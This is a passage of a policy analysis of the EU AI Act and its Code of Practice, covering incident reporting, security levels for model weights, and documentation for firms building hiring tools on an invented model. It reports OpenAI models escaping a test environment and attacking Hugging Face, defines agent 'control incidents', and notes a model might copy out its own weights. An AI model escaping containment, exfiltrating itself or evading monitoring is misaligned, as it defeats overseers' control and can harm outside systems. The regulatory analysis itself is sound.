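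Whether OpenAI had to report at all is less clear. Nobody died, and any disruption was probably not irreversible, since Hugging Face contained the attack. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) says that no customer data was stolen, which makes an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations less likely. The remaining criterion is serious harm to property, which, in Taylor Wessing's account of the draft guidance, depends on factors including the significance of the property and the permanence of the damage. A compromised server that engineers can rebuild does not obviously qualify.

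The OECD's monitor nevertheless classed the event as an incident because it disrupted infrastructure. The OECD's definition is less strict, since it does not require a disruption of critical infrastructure to be serious or irreversible.

The Act exempts research and testing before release. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that this probably takes the whole case outside the reporting duty, because the test was internal and the model unreleased. But GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, as the business association DIGITAL SME points out, and a model's indirect involvement is enough to trigger the duty. Recital 115 of the Act also refers to serious incidents that arise from a model's "development or use". OpenAI could answer that the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, as it has said, and that a recital cannot override an article.

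Commentators therefore disagree about whether the incident is reportable. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Herbosch and Bastians (2026) consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be. Fischer and Presta link to the same article when they write that the definition arguably would not cover the attack.

OpenAI probably had to report under the Code, but it is unclear whether it also had to under the Act. The Code covers serious cyberattacks and a model's "entire lifecycle", and its definition of model use includes use by the signatory itself. If OpenAI had stayed silent, the AI Office would have struggled to fine it for breaking the Code alone.

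A completed form would have answered several questions that the public accounts leave open, including what OpenAI thought the AI Office should do. However, the item on "the model involved" refers to only one model, and this case involved at least two. The item on near misses covers only patterns from monitoring after release, so OpenAI could have left out warning signs from earlier internal tests. A form also could not guarantee a detailed report, since the Code requires only a level of detail "appropriate for the severity of the incident". OpenAI's voluntary documents had not satisfied the AI Office, and a company could provide just as little information in the form's nine fields.

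Even the number of reports is uncertain. In early September TNW, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI had filed one about the German wiki. On 18 September Euractiv wrote that the company had reported the Hugging Face attack, but neither the wiki incident nor one in May involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Euractiv's account is later and more specific, so it is probably right. A public register listing each report's number, date and a one-line summary would have prevented the confusion.

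### The parts that are ready

A common format needs little new research. The European Commission already has a form, and the OECD published a common reporting framework in 2025 with 29 criteria, seven of them compulsory. The Commission wants to align its approach to high-risk systems with that framework. EN 18286, the quality management standard, should also help, because Article 17 requires a provider's quality system to include procedures for reporting serious incidents. A committee could combine this material and add the missing fields: the report's status, a shared reference number, every model involved, whether the victim knows, and the dates when the event occurred, was detected, was linked to the model and was reported.

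Categories of incident are nearly as developed. In October 2026 three US agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA, published voluntary practices that distinguish cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or information, from "control incidents", in which an AI agent compromises its operator's controls by taking significant actions that nobody instructed. Hoefer explains that a control incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, but not if an attacker's hidden instructions are the main cause.

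The Hugging Face attack fits both descriptions, so a standard should let companies report an incident under more than one category. It should also require them to record whether the model was in training, testing or internal use, or already on the market.

AI has no agreed severity scale, but scales from other industries offer useful examples. The international scale for nuclear events has seven levels, and an event can reach level 3 without hurting anyone if no safety barrier remained. A scale for AI could likewise score actual harm and failed safeguards separately. A model that left its test environment but still faced a second barrier would rank below one that faced none. The first version would need some arbitrary thresholds, but these would matter less than arbitrary limits on dangerous abilities because they would only be used to sort reports.

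A standard could keep the Code's deadlines but define more clearly when they start. A short alert within 72 hours would be a worthwhile addition, since it would match the deadlines under the GDPR and for the second step under NIS2. Fischer and Presta note that from the start of 2027, New York and Illinois will also require reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

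Companies are also setting their own deadlines. OpenAI has pledged to disclose safety incidents within six to twelve days, according to The Business Index's *OpenAI Gives Itself Six Days to Confess AI Safety Failures* (2026). Even six days is longer than the Code allows for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office.

### Near misses, causation and internal use

Hennis observes that the Act never mentions near misses, while the Code makes them relevant to identifying risks, reassessing a company's framework and updating a Model Report. The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. This definition is very broad, because most errors could lead to a serious incident in some imaginable scenario. The US practices narrow the idea to events that created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. This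 is better, but two companies could still count near misses very differently.

GovAI, a think tank, wants compulsory reporting to include near misses. The case is strong, because disasters are too rare to learn much from. But the volume of reports could be a problem. If a company ran 10 million agent sessions a month and one in 100,000 crossed a boundary, it would have to report 1,200 events a year. The AI Office's small safety staff could not read that many reports from each company carefully.

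EU aviation law addresses the difficulty by listing types of event that pilots, engineers and controllers must report even if no one is harmed. A similar list for AI might include any unauthorised access to an outside system and any attempt to disable monitoring. Companies could report these events individually and report only totals for other events. Nobody has yet tested such a list on real data, so it should begin as a trial.

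Companies also need a reason to be candid. A good report shows the regulator which safeguards failed, but Hoefer notes that it would be just as useful to someone suing the company. According to Hennis, a recital in the Code states that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". This may reassure a company's lawyers a little, but it does not stop a court from using the facts in the report. GovAI recommends trying out safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early. A standards body cannot grant that protection, because only legislators can limit what courts and regulators do with evidence.

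Causation is harder still. If criminals use Larch, a search engine and a hired expert to plan an attack, no accepted method can separate the model's share of the result. A standard could at least require companies to grade their evidence, as drug safety experts do when they sort suspected side effects into categories such as "certain", "probable" and "possible". AI companies would need to keep the necessary logs to do this. But Hugging Face could not tell at first whose model had attacked it. GovAI therefore recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer and rules on which data companies must preserve. A grading scheme would depend on both.

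The main obstacle to standardising reports of incidents during training, testing and internal use is the Act's exemption for research. A technical committee could easily draft a form for such incidents, but it has no power to narrow the exemption. GovAI wants reporting rules to cover these incidents. Küsters suggests that the Commission clarify the position through the Code or guidance on Article 55, or create a separate reporting channel. He notes that aviation authorities investigate accidents on test flights as well as on ordinary ones. Unless legislators narrow the exemption or the Court of Justice interprets it narrowly, many of these reports will be voluntary.

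## What level of security should the rules demand for the most capable models?

A developer cannot recover a stolen model by filing an incident report. Once thieves have Larch's weights, its output filter and trained refusals offer as little protection as if the developer had published the weights.

Article 55(1)(d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The duty applies whether a company offers the model on its own or inside a product, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*. *Recital 115*, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, lists the dangers as accidental leaks, unauthorised releases, ways round safety measures, cyberattacks and theft, and suggests securing weights, algorithms, servers and data sets. Neither recital specifies how capable a thief the company has to stop, which mostly determines the cost of security.

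### What a thief could take

The weights are the most valuable target, because they contain the result of the whole training run and anybody with enough chips can use them. If Larch has 400 billion parameters and each takes up two bytes, the file is 800 gigabytes. A thief could copy it in about 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the developer caps outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights at one megabyte a second, the same copy takes more than nine days, which gives a security team time to notice.

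Such a cap does not protect an algorithmic secret, like a cheaper training method, because an engineer can write it on one page or remember it. Access is worth stealing too, since someone with an employee's credentials might use a version of the model that has no safeguards, without copying anything.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) catalogued 38 ways of attacking a model's weights and introduced the best-known scale for how well they are secured. The scale has five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each defined by the kind of attacker it should probably stop.

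| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
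| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND also listed measures for each level, but it relied on expert judgement to match them to attackers. It thought that no company could yet reach SL5, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to do so.

### How the Code lost its number

The first draft of the Code covered safety and security in a single measure. Participants asked for more concrete requirements, so the chairs specified a security level in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and said they expected comments on it. Signatories would protect unreleased weights and "associated assets" such as algorithmic insights in line with SL3. The draft encouraged companies that expected state attacks to aim for SL4 or above. It also tied its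 measures to existing standards, sometimes citing numbered controls from NIST 800-53, the American government's catalogue of security measures.

The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) changed the level to "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and gave SL4 and SL5 as examples of higher goals. METR's sample framework for this draft adopted SL3 as its minimum.

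The final Code does not specify a security level. Under Measure 6.1, each company defines its own Security Goal by naming the attackers its defences should stop. The Code still cites RAND's report, but only as an example of the guidance that companies compare their security measures against in their Model Reports.

The change is smaller than it looks, because every Security Goal must cover insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the chapter, defines the latter as operations comparable to those of ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million, with major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company. RAND describes the SL3 attacker in the same terms, except that the budget is in dollars. A company that plans only for weaker attackers therefore does not comply with the Code, although the Code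 never mentions SL3.

The rules cover states less clearly. They include them only as "other expected threat actors", so a company must plan for an attack by a state only if it expects one. A frontier developer could hardly claim that no intelligence service wants its weights, but it could still expect only a fairly modest attack.

A fixed level lets the AI Office compare companies, and it protects the careful ones. Strong security slows research because engineers can no longer copy weights freely or install whatever software they like, so a company that tightens its rules alone may lose ground to a rival. But a fixed level would also have tied a European code to a private American scale that RAND could revise or abandon, and the words "or equivalent" would have let anyone using another scale dispute how much security was required.

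A company that sets its own security goal can fit it to its circumstances and raise it without a new code. But Larch's developer could stop at the compulsory minimum while a rival prepared for attacks by the intelligence services of major powers, and both might satisfy the Code.

The final text also protects algorithms less than the earlier drafts did. The second draft covered algorithmic insights, and the third added training data and training code. In the final appendix, the detailed measures on storage and access cover "unreleased model parameters", so training methods get little protection beyond the general security of the company's network. Recital 115 mentions algorithms, so a company that followed only the appendix might not comply with the Act.

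### What the appendix requires

Appendix 4 contains 25 objectives, each with at least one measure for achieving it. Some measures are ordinary office security, such as multi-factor authentication, email filters and prompt software updates. Others concern the model's weights directly. A company must keep a register of every device that stores the weights, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, receive an alert if somebody copies them to an unmanaged device, and check at least every six months who has access to them.

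To guard against insiders, the appendix requires background checks on people who could reach the weights, training in spotting suspicious behaviour, and periodic tests of staff integrity. The glossary defines insider threats broadly, covering senior managers, disgruntled employees, spies who have taken a job at the company, and the model itself, which might copy its own weights out. Companies must therefore run models in sandboxes, sealed-off environments that limit what a program can reach. OpenAI's models escaped from a testing environment in July 2026.

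A company may replace any listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. For example, if its cloud supplier keeps encryption keys in a different kind of secure chip from the one the Code names, the company can use that chip and justify the choice in its Model Report. A standards committee could keep this format almost unchanged, since it gives auditors something definite to look for without forcing every company to buy the same equipment.

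Other parts would need firmer wording. The second draft called for frequent security reviews by an accredited third party. The final Code calls for regular outside reviews "if internal expertise is inadequate", which the company will usually be the first to judge. Companies may also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable, and there is no fixed point at which all of them apply.

### When weights are public

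Commitment 6 stops applying to a model once the company publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Even a company that plans to publish the weights must protect them until it does. This makes sense because a thief may get the weights before the company has finished its safety tests or decided against releasing them.

The Code also exempts any model whose capabilities are inferior to those of a model that anybody can download. A thief would do better to download the stronger one. But the exemption does not specify a test for comparing the models, and one may be stronger in some capabilities and weaker in others. Suppose a downloadable model beats Larch on general benchmarks but solves only 40 per cent of the hacking exercises, against Larch's 58. A thief interested in hacking would still want Larch. A standard should grant the exemption only if the downloadable model is at least as strong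 in every capability that matters for a systemic risk.

The exemption also limits how long expensive protection has to last. If downloadable models were always a year behind, a company would need to guard each new model during training and for about a year afterward.

### Where the laboratories stand

Companies publish more about which attackers they aim to stop than about whether they could stop them. When Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it intended them to stop attacks by criminals, corporate spies and most employees. It excluded states that target the company specifically, and insiders who have, or can request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. A Security Goal that excluded those insiders would fall short of the Code, because the insiders the Code covers include senior researchers.

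The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's framework recommended security roughly in line with SL2, which is below the Code's minimum, for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or CBRN weapons. They recommended SL3 for models that could greatly speed up AI research and SL4 for those that could fully automate it. These recommendations were for the whole field, and Google's own defences may well be stronger.

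Neither document establishes what a determined attacker could achieve. The AI Office apparently did not know, since in August 2026 it was still asking developers how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model.

### What existing standards cover

Unlike risk assessment, security has many standards. The most widely used, ISO/IEC 27001, covers how an organisation manages information security. Its 2022 edition lists 93 controls, including staff screening, supplier checks and physical security. An organisation seeking certification chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers and which risks it will accept. An AI company could therefore hold a valid certificate that does not cover the computers storing its model weights.

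ETSI's EN 304 223, which grew out of a British government code of practice, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles run from design to the end of a model's life. It covers problems that general standards miss, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material in the training data. But the baseline is meant for ordinary chatbot developers as well as frontier laboratories, and it is not designed to stop an intelligence service.

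JTC 21's draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, is part of its work on high-risk systems. It supports Article 15 of the Act, which requires these systems to withstand attempts to change their behaviour or extract confidential information. A company selling hiring software needs such a standard, but it is not designed to protect the data centres or research staff of the developer of the underlying model.

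Most duties under the Cyber Resilience Act apply only from December 2027, when manufacturers will have to design their products securely and fix flaws after sale. The law does little to protect an unreleased model on its developer's servers, because the model is not a product on the market. A high-risk AI system that meets the law's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but legislators included no equivalent provision for Article 55.

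| Document | Unreleased weights | Insiders | State attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 27001 | Only if the company includes them | Screening and access controls | No set level of attacker |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | As one asset among others | Baseline controls | No specific target |
| prEN 18282 | Not its purpose | Not its purpose | No specific target |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Generally outside its scope | Not its purpose | No specific target |

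A company could follow all four and still lose its weights to a foreign state, or to a trusted researcher who works for one. Citing existing documents would not close this gap. But a committee could start from ISO/IEC 27001, require its scope to include the weights and training methods, add the Code's 25 objectives, and specify the attacker that companies must defend against.

### Two events in October 2026

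Cathedral, a security startup, used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The agents reached salary records and internal messages (Abdullahi, 2026, *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but no model weights, source code or conversations. It accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

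If Anthropic's account is right, the agents either failed to cross the barrier between its office systems and its models or never tried. The intrusion is therefore weak evidence about how hard the weights are to steal. But office data can help with a later theft, because a spy who knows what employees earn and complain about has a better idea of whom to approach.

The case also shows that the Code's list in Appendix 4 lacks an objective on suppliers. Europa Press' *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026) attributed the intrusion to flaws in other companies' business software. ISO/IEC 27001 and EN 304 223 both cover suppliers, so a standard could reuse their text. It could also set rules for uninvited testers, since the Code protects outside evaluators of models from retaliation, but not people who probe a company's network.

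On 9 October authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026). Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

Whatever the court decides, the allegation describes a threat that the Code handles poorly. A microphone in a meeting room can pick up research plans and training methods, even though it cannot copy 800 gigabytes of weights. The Code calls for regular inspections of data centres and "other sensitive working environments" for unauthorised devices, but the purpose is to keep people away from systems that host the weights, and an executive conference room contains no such systems. Under the third draft, secrets discussed there could have counted as associated assets. A standard should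 restore that term and extend the inspections to rooms where staff discuss such secrets.

### Can anybody check it?

Auditors already know how to check most of the security measures the Code lists. They can look at the register of devices, try to log in with an expired account and ask to see the last review of access rights. This makes cybersecurity the most ready of the four Article 55 duties for a standard on what companies must do. A common form for incident reports would be easier to write, but it would cover only how companies describe harm.

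Proving that the defences achieve SL3 is much harder. Suppose the developer of Larch hires five teams, one after another, each with the resources in the Code's definition, and all five fail to steal the weights. By the formula used earlier for clean test results, the 95 per cent upper bound on an attacker's chance of success is

1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 45%.

To bring it below 10 per cent, 29 teams would have to fail. At €1 million each, that would cost €29 million, and the developer would have changed its systems long before the last team finished. A standard could reasonably require one such test every year or two to search for weaknesses, but a pass should not count as proof that the developer has reached the security level.

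European banks already go through something similar. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, the EU's law on cybersecurity in finance, authorities select important financial firms for simulated attacks on their live systems, normally at least every three years. The active phase of each test lasts at least 12 weeks. Afterwards the firm sends the authority a summary of the findings and a plan for fixing the problems, without publicly revealing anything that would help an attacker. The authority then confirms that the test met the rules.

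AI companies could adopt this system and add a decoy for the testers to try to steal, a file of random numbers as large as the weights and stored in the same way, so that a successful theft would leak nothing. The AI Office would learn which attacker the testers imitated, how far they got and when the company would fix the faults. Officials could read the full report on the company's premises.

Under the current Code, signatories describe all their security measures in the Model Reports they send to the AI Office. With 5 to 15 companies reporting, the Office could hold descriptions of nearly every frontier laboratory's defences, which would make it an attractive target itself. Keeping the details at the companies would reduce that risk but make it harder for officials to compare the companies' defences.

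### How high to set the bar

The rules should set SL3, or the Code's equivalent description, as the minimum for every model with systemic risk unless a downloadable model has overtaken it. This would add little burden for signatories, who have already agreed to defend against nearly the same attacker, but it would stop a company from using vague wording to hide a low security goal. It might also affect developers outside Europe, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested in July 2025 that the chapter could shape what is expected of frontier developers worldwide.

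SL3 is too low for the most dangerous models because it is not designed to stop state agencies, and states have the strongest motive to steal a model that can attack hardened infrastructure or automate AI research. A company whose own framework puts a model in a tier with such capabilities should have to meet SL4 before it finishes training the model. The cost, which is the usual objection, would fall hardest on smaller developers, but few of them are likely to have models at that tier, and the exemption for overtaken models would release those that do from the expense fairly soon.

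Requiring SL5 now would be pointless if no company can comply. Reaching it would probably involve intelligence about planned attacks and government vetting of staff. The Commission cannot provide either, and American laboratories would get both from the US government. The Code allows redactions in a Model Report where national security law requires them, so the AI Office may see less of a laboratory's security the more that laboratory relies on its government for protection.

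The description of any security level the rules name will become outdated. RAND and the Code both measure attackers by their people, time and money, and AI agents are changing what attackers can do with each of these. If agents can do most of the work of ten professionals, a criminal with €100,000 may soon be as dangerous as the €1 million group in the glossary. A standard should therefore describe what the attacker can do as well as the resources the attack takes, and that description should be revised every year.

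## How does model documentation feed into the standards for high-risk systems?

A company that sells a high-risk AI system must show that the whole system complies with the AI Act, including any parts it bought. It has to prove that the system's data were suitable, that its results are accurate, and that it keeps working when something unexpected happens. If the system runs on someone else's model, the model's provider holds much of the evidence. The secrecy that protects the model from theft also keeps information from the companies that build on it.

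Quill, an invented Dutch company with 40 employees, is in this position. It sells software that scores job applications from 0 to 100, and its customers interview everyone who scores at least 70. The software runs on Larch, the invented model from earlier, which Quill pays to use over the internet. Hiring is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Quill is the provider of a high-risk system. But Quill did not train Larch and has never seen any of the roughly 21 trillion tokens of its training data.

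### What authorities and customers learn about a model

Annex XI lists the information that a model provider must keep ready for the AI Office and national authorities. Annex XII lists the much smaller set of information that it must give to downstream providers, who build the model into their own AI systems.

| Information about the model | Authorities (Annex XI) | Downstream providers (Annex XII) |
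|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable use, release date, licence | Yes | Yes |
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Format of inputs and outputs; tools needed to integrate the model | Yes | Yes, plus the maximum input size |
| Type and origin of the data; how the provider cleaned and filtered them | Yes | Yes |
| Amount and main characteristics of the data; how the provider chose them | Yes | No |
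| Methods for detecting unsuitable sources and biases | Yes | No |
| Training methods and the reasons for design choices | Yes | No |
| Computing power and energy used | Yes | No |
| Evaluation strategy, results and adversarial testing, for models with systemic risk | Yes | No |

The Code's Model Documentation Form combines most of this in one document and marks each item as intended for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. The level of detail sometimes differs too. For example, the AI Office can obtain the number of parameters to two significant figures, while Quill gets only a range.

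Annex XII sets only a minimum, because Article 53 requires documentation that enables downstream providers to meet their own duties. Signatories of the Code promise to answer requests for further information that a customer needs for this purpose, normally within 14 days. Quill can therefore ask for more than the annex lists, but Larch's developer can refuse to reveal trade secrets.

### What Quill has to prove

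Under Articles 9 to 15, Quill must manage the system's risks, use suitable data, write technical documentation, keep logs, give employers clear instructions, allow for human oversight, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires the company to have a quality management system.

Quill can handle the logs and human oversight mostly alone, but the technical documentation is harder. Under Annex IV, it must describe the training data where relevant, including their main characteristics and how they were obtained and selected. Larch's developer must record these facts for the authorities but need not give them to Quill. An authority investigating Quill could therefore obtain, through the AI Office, information about Larch that Quill was unable to include in its own documentation.

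It is also unclear how far Article 10, on data, applies to a bought-in model. The article requires training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. On a broad reading, this includes the text that Larch was trained on. Quill could hardly comply, because Larch's developer did not select those 21 trillion tokens with Dutch job applications in mind. On a narrow reading, only the rules on testing data apply to Quill under Article 10(6), because Quill did not train a model.

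The narrow reading is more workable, but the wording does not clearly support it. Article 10(6) covers systems that do not use "techniques involving the training of AI models", and Quill's system depends on a trained model. If the narrow reading is right, Quill has to be especially careful with its test data, because nobody else is responsible for checking whether Larch's training data suits recruitment.

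### Where the European standards stand

Harmonised standards should eventually set out how Quill can meet these requirements. Their development is hard to follow from outside because ongoing projects are confidential (European Trade Union Confederation, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2025). Outsiders usually see a draft only when it reaches public enquiry, the stage at which anyone can comment. Even then, they may have to pay for it. DIN, the German standards body, sells the risk management draft from €173.40 (DIN, 2026). In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

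| Standard | Latest known status | What public texts show about bought-in models |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Harmonised on 14 October 2026 | The enquiry draft requires companies to assess and monitor suppliers |
| prEN 18228, risk management | German enquiry ended on 11 November 2026 | Covers risks associated with the system; no specific rule in its published scope |
| prEN 18284, data quality and governance | With the Commission in July 2026; enquiry planned for September | Unclear |
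| prEN 18283, bias | With the Commission in July 2026; enquiry planned for September | Unclear |
| Accuracy and robustness | No general draft in the July 2026 status list | Unclear |

Most of the July information comes from *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) by Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat. In October, the European Parliament still described everything except EN 18286 as under development.

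The standards for accuracy and robustness seem to be furthest behind. Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official quality portal, listed the subject as prEN 18229-2 in an earlier list but uses that number for transparency in its 2026 list. A separate draft on the accuracy of computer vision has completed its enquiry, but it will not help a company whose software processes text.

The Commission cited EN 18286 through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert. The standard helps Quill show that it is properly organised, but does not show that the hiring tool is accurate or fair.

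CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft, *prEN 18286* (2025), has a detailed clause on suppliers, although the published wording may differ. It requires a company to set criteria for choosing suppliers, monitor those suppliers, and keep what they supply "within the control of its quality management system". It also recommends telling suppliers what the company requires, including any checks it plans to make at their premises. This communication is optional because the draft uses "should", which marks a recommendation in standards, rather than "shall", which marks a requirement.

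These rules suit a manufacturer that buys brakes and can inspect the factory, but Quill is unlikely to be able to inspect a frontier laboratory. Clause 9.2 makes the selection criteria proportionate to risk, and Quill could keep control mainly by testing what it receives. However, the draft also requires reproducible tests, and a hosted model can change between tests. The draft recommends linking each version of a system to the specific models inside it, which works only if the supplier identifies its model versions properly.

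The risk management draft leaves similar choices to Quill. It covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights throughout a system's life, and requires providers to set their own objective criteria for acceptable risk, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*. Quill must therefore consider hazards from Larch as well as those in its own software. CEN's *prEN 18282* (2026) explains that the separate cybersecurity draft explicitly covers tampering with pre-trained components.

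Companies like Quill can raise these problems during the enquiries, but perhaps too late to change the first editions. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. If an enquiry is positive and CEN and CENELEC skip the formal vote, comments will go into the next version, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. Quill could then correctly point out that it has no access to certain training data and still have to work with a first edition that doesn't address the problem.

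A planned technical report will explain how the standards fit together. BSI's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* states that the report will contain no requirements and give no presumption of conformity. The report therefore cannot fill gaps in the standards.

### Four requirements for the hiring tool

The gap is much wider for some requirements than for others. The table assumes that Larch's developer supplies the Annex XII minimum and a general account of the model's abilities and limits.

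| Requirement | What the documentation supplies | What Quill can test | What stays missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Type and origin of Larch's training data; how its developer cleaned them | Whether its own test applications resemble those that customers receive | How well the training data cover Dutch jobs, qualifications and groups of applicants |
| Bias | Little beyond general warnings | Whether changing a name changes who gets an interview | The cause, and what Larch's developer did to look for bias |
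| Accuracy | General abilities and limits | Whether scores match the judgement of experienced recruiters | Whether Larch saw any published test material during training |
| Robustness | Input formats and maximum size | Whether scores change with a new layout or spelling mistakes | Known failures, and what the next model update will change |

For bias, Quill could write two versions of 2,000 applications that are identical except for the name, one typically Dutch and one typically Moroccan. Suppose that in 130 pairs only the Dutch-named applicant reaches 70 points, and in 70 pairs only the Moroccan-named one does. The gap in interview rates is (130 − 70) / 2,000, or 3 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent interval is

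3% ± 1.96 × √(200 − 60² / 2,000) / 2,000,

or about 1.6 to 4.4 points. Chance alone is therefore an unlikely explanation.

Quill has found this bias without knowing anything about Larch's training data. It can remove names from the model's input and repeat the test. But Larch's output may also depend on a school, a postcode or a language certificate, and Quill would have to guess which to test next. If Larch's developer had already found such a pattern, a one-page note describing it could save Quill weeks of work.

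Testing real applicants by ethnicity requires sensitive personal data, and EU privacy law restricts its use. Article 4a, which the Omnibus added, lets companies use such data to detect and correct bias if artificial or anonymised data would not be enough, subject to strict safeguards. The permission also covers model providers, so Larch's developer could investigate too, but Article 4a does not require it to.

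Testing accuracy depends less on the supplier, because Quill can compare its scores with recruiters' decisions on private applications that are unlikely to be in Larch's training data. The harder problem is that recruiters make mistakes and have prejudices, so close agreement with them may only show that the tool copies them well. More documentation from Larch's developer would not solve this.

Quill depends on its supplier most for robustness. Suppose an application scores 71 on Monday, Larch's developer updates the model overnight, and the same application scores 66 on Tuesday. The applicant loses an interview although Quill changed nothing. If the update also affects the tool's compliance in a way that Quill did not foresee in its original assessment, it may count as a substantial modification, in which case Quill would have to assess the tool again.

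For most high-risk systems, including hiring tools, the provider carries out this assessment itself, so nobody outside Quill has to look at these gaps before the tool goes on sale. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that the assessment includes the provider's quality management system.

### What Article 25 now requires

Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The paragraph originally covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. The Omnibus added AI models, so Larch's developer can no longer argue that the paragraph does not apply to it.

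The agreement need not include any particular document or test result. Quill and the developer must work out what is "necessary", and they may disagree. Article 25(5) protects trade secrets in connection with paragraphs 2 and 3 but does not mention paragraph 4. According to Recital 88, however, suppliers should help without compromising their trade secrets, so the developer can probably still rely on this protection.

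Suppliers of free and open-source tools need no written agreement, but this exemption does not cover general-purpose models. A developer that publishes a smaller model's weights may therefore be exempt from writing Annex XII documentation but still need a written agreement with every company that uses the model in a high-risk system, even though it may not know who those companies are. A licence with suitable terms might be enough, though the Act does not settle this.

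Quill might still prefer an open model. It would receive less documentation, but it could keep one version for years, test that version as often as it liked and examine its inner workings. This may do more for robustness than full documentation of a model that its supplier can change at any time.

Other parts of Article 25 make a company the provider of a finished system if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that instructs a general chatbot to rank applicants could meet the last condition without realising it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think tank report, points out that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be especially hard to identify.

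Under the Omnibus, the chatbot's maker must then help the employer, where relevant, by providing sufficient technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. The maker does not have to provide this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Many makers will surely add that condition to their terms, leaving the employer with a provider's duties and no right to this help. Larch's developer cannot use this exemption against Quill, because the exemption does not apply to written agreements under paragraph 4.

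Modifying a model is a separate matter, for which the Commission's guidelines set the threshold of about a third of the original training compute. Suppose Quill fine-tunes Larch on 20,000 old applications, or about 50 million tokens. With Larch's 400 billion parameters, this takes

6 × 400 billion × 50 million = 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

The threshold is about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP, some 140,000 times the compute Quill used, so Quill does not become a model provider. It must still ensure that the 20,000 applications meet Article 10. If Quill did cross the threshold, it would have to document only its own modification and would learn nothing more about Larch's original data.

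### When one company makes both model and tool

If Larch's developer launched its own hiring tool, it could use its complete records on the model. It would also be competing with Quill while deciding how much Quill learns about Larch, so it would have a commercial reason to share no more than the law or a contract requires.

The two tools would also have different supervisors, a Dutch authority for Quill and the AI Office for its competitor. Under Article 75, as amended by the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises a system if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and its model. Hiring systems are not among the exceptions, which include systems in regulated products and critical infrastructure, certain systems that police, border authorities and financial institutions provide, and systems for the administration of justice.

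The AI Office also supervises systems built into very large online platforms, whoever made the model. A hiring tool inside LinkedIn is one likely example. National authorities still supervise independent employers that use any of these tools.

This arrangement should work well for integrated companies, because one authority can examine the model and the system together. For Quill, the Dutch authority may need the AI Office's help to learn why Larch behaves as it does. The two regulators could also expect different evidence for the same kind of tool, but a common standard would make that less likely.

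### How much time is left

The Omnibus postponed the requirements, which now apply to Quill from 2 December 2027 and to high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028.

A hiring tool already on the market before its deadline can stay there without meeting the new requirements as long as its design does not change significantly. Quill could lose this exemption if Larch's developer withdraws the old version in 2028, because Quill would then have to move to a new one, which could well count as a significant change.

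### Trade secrets and security

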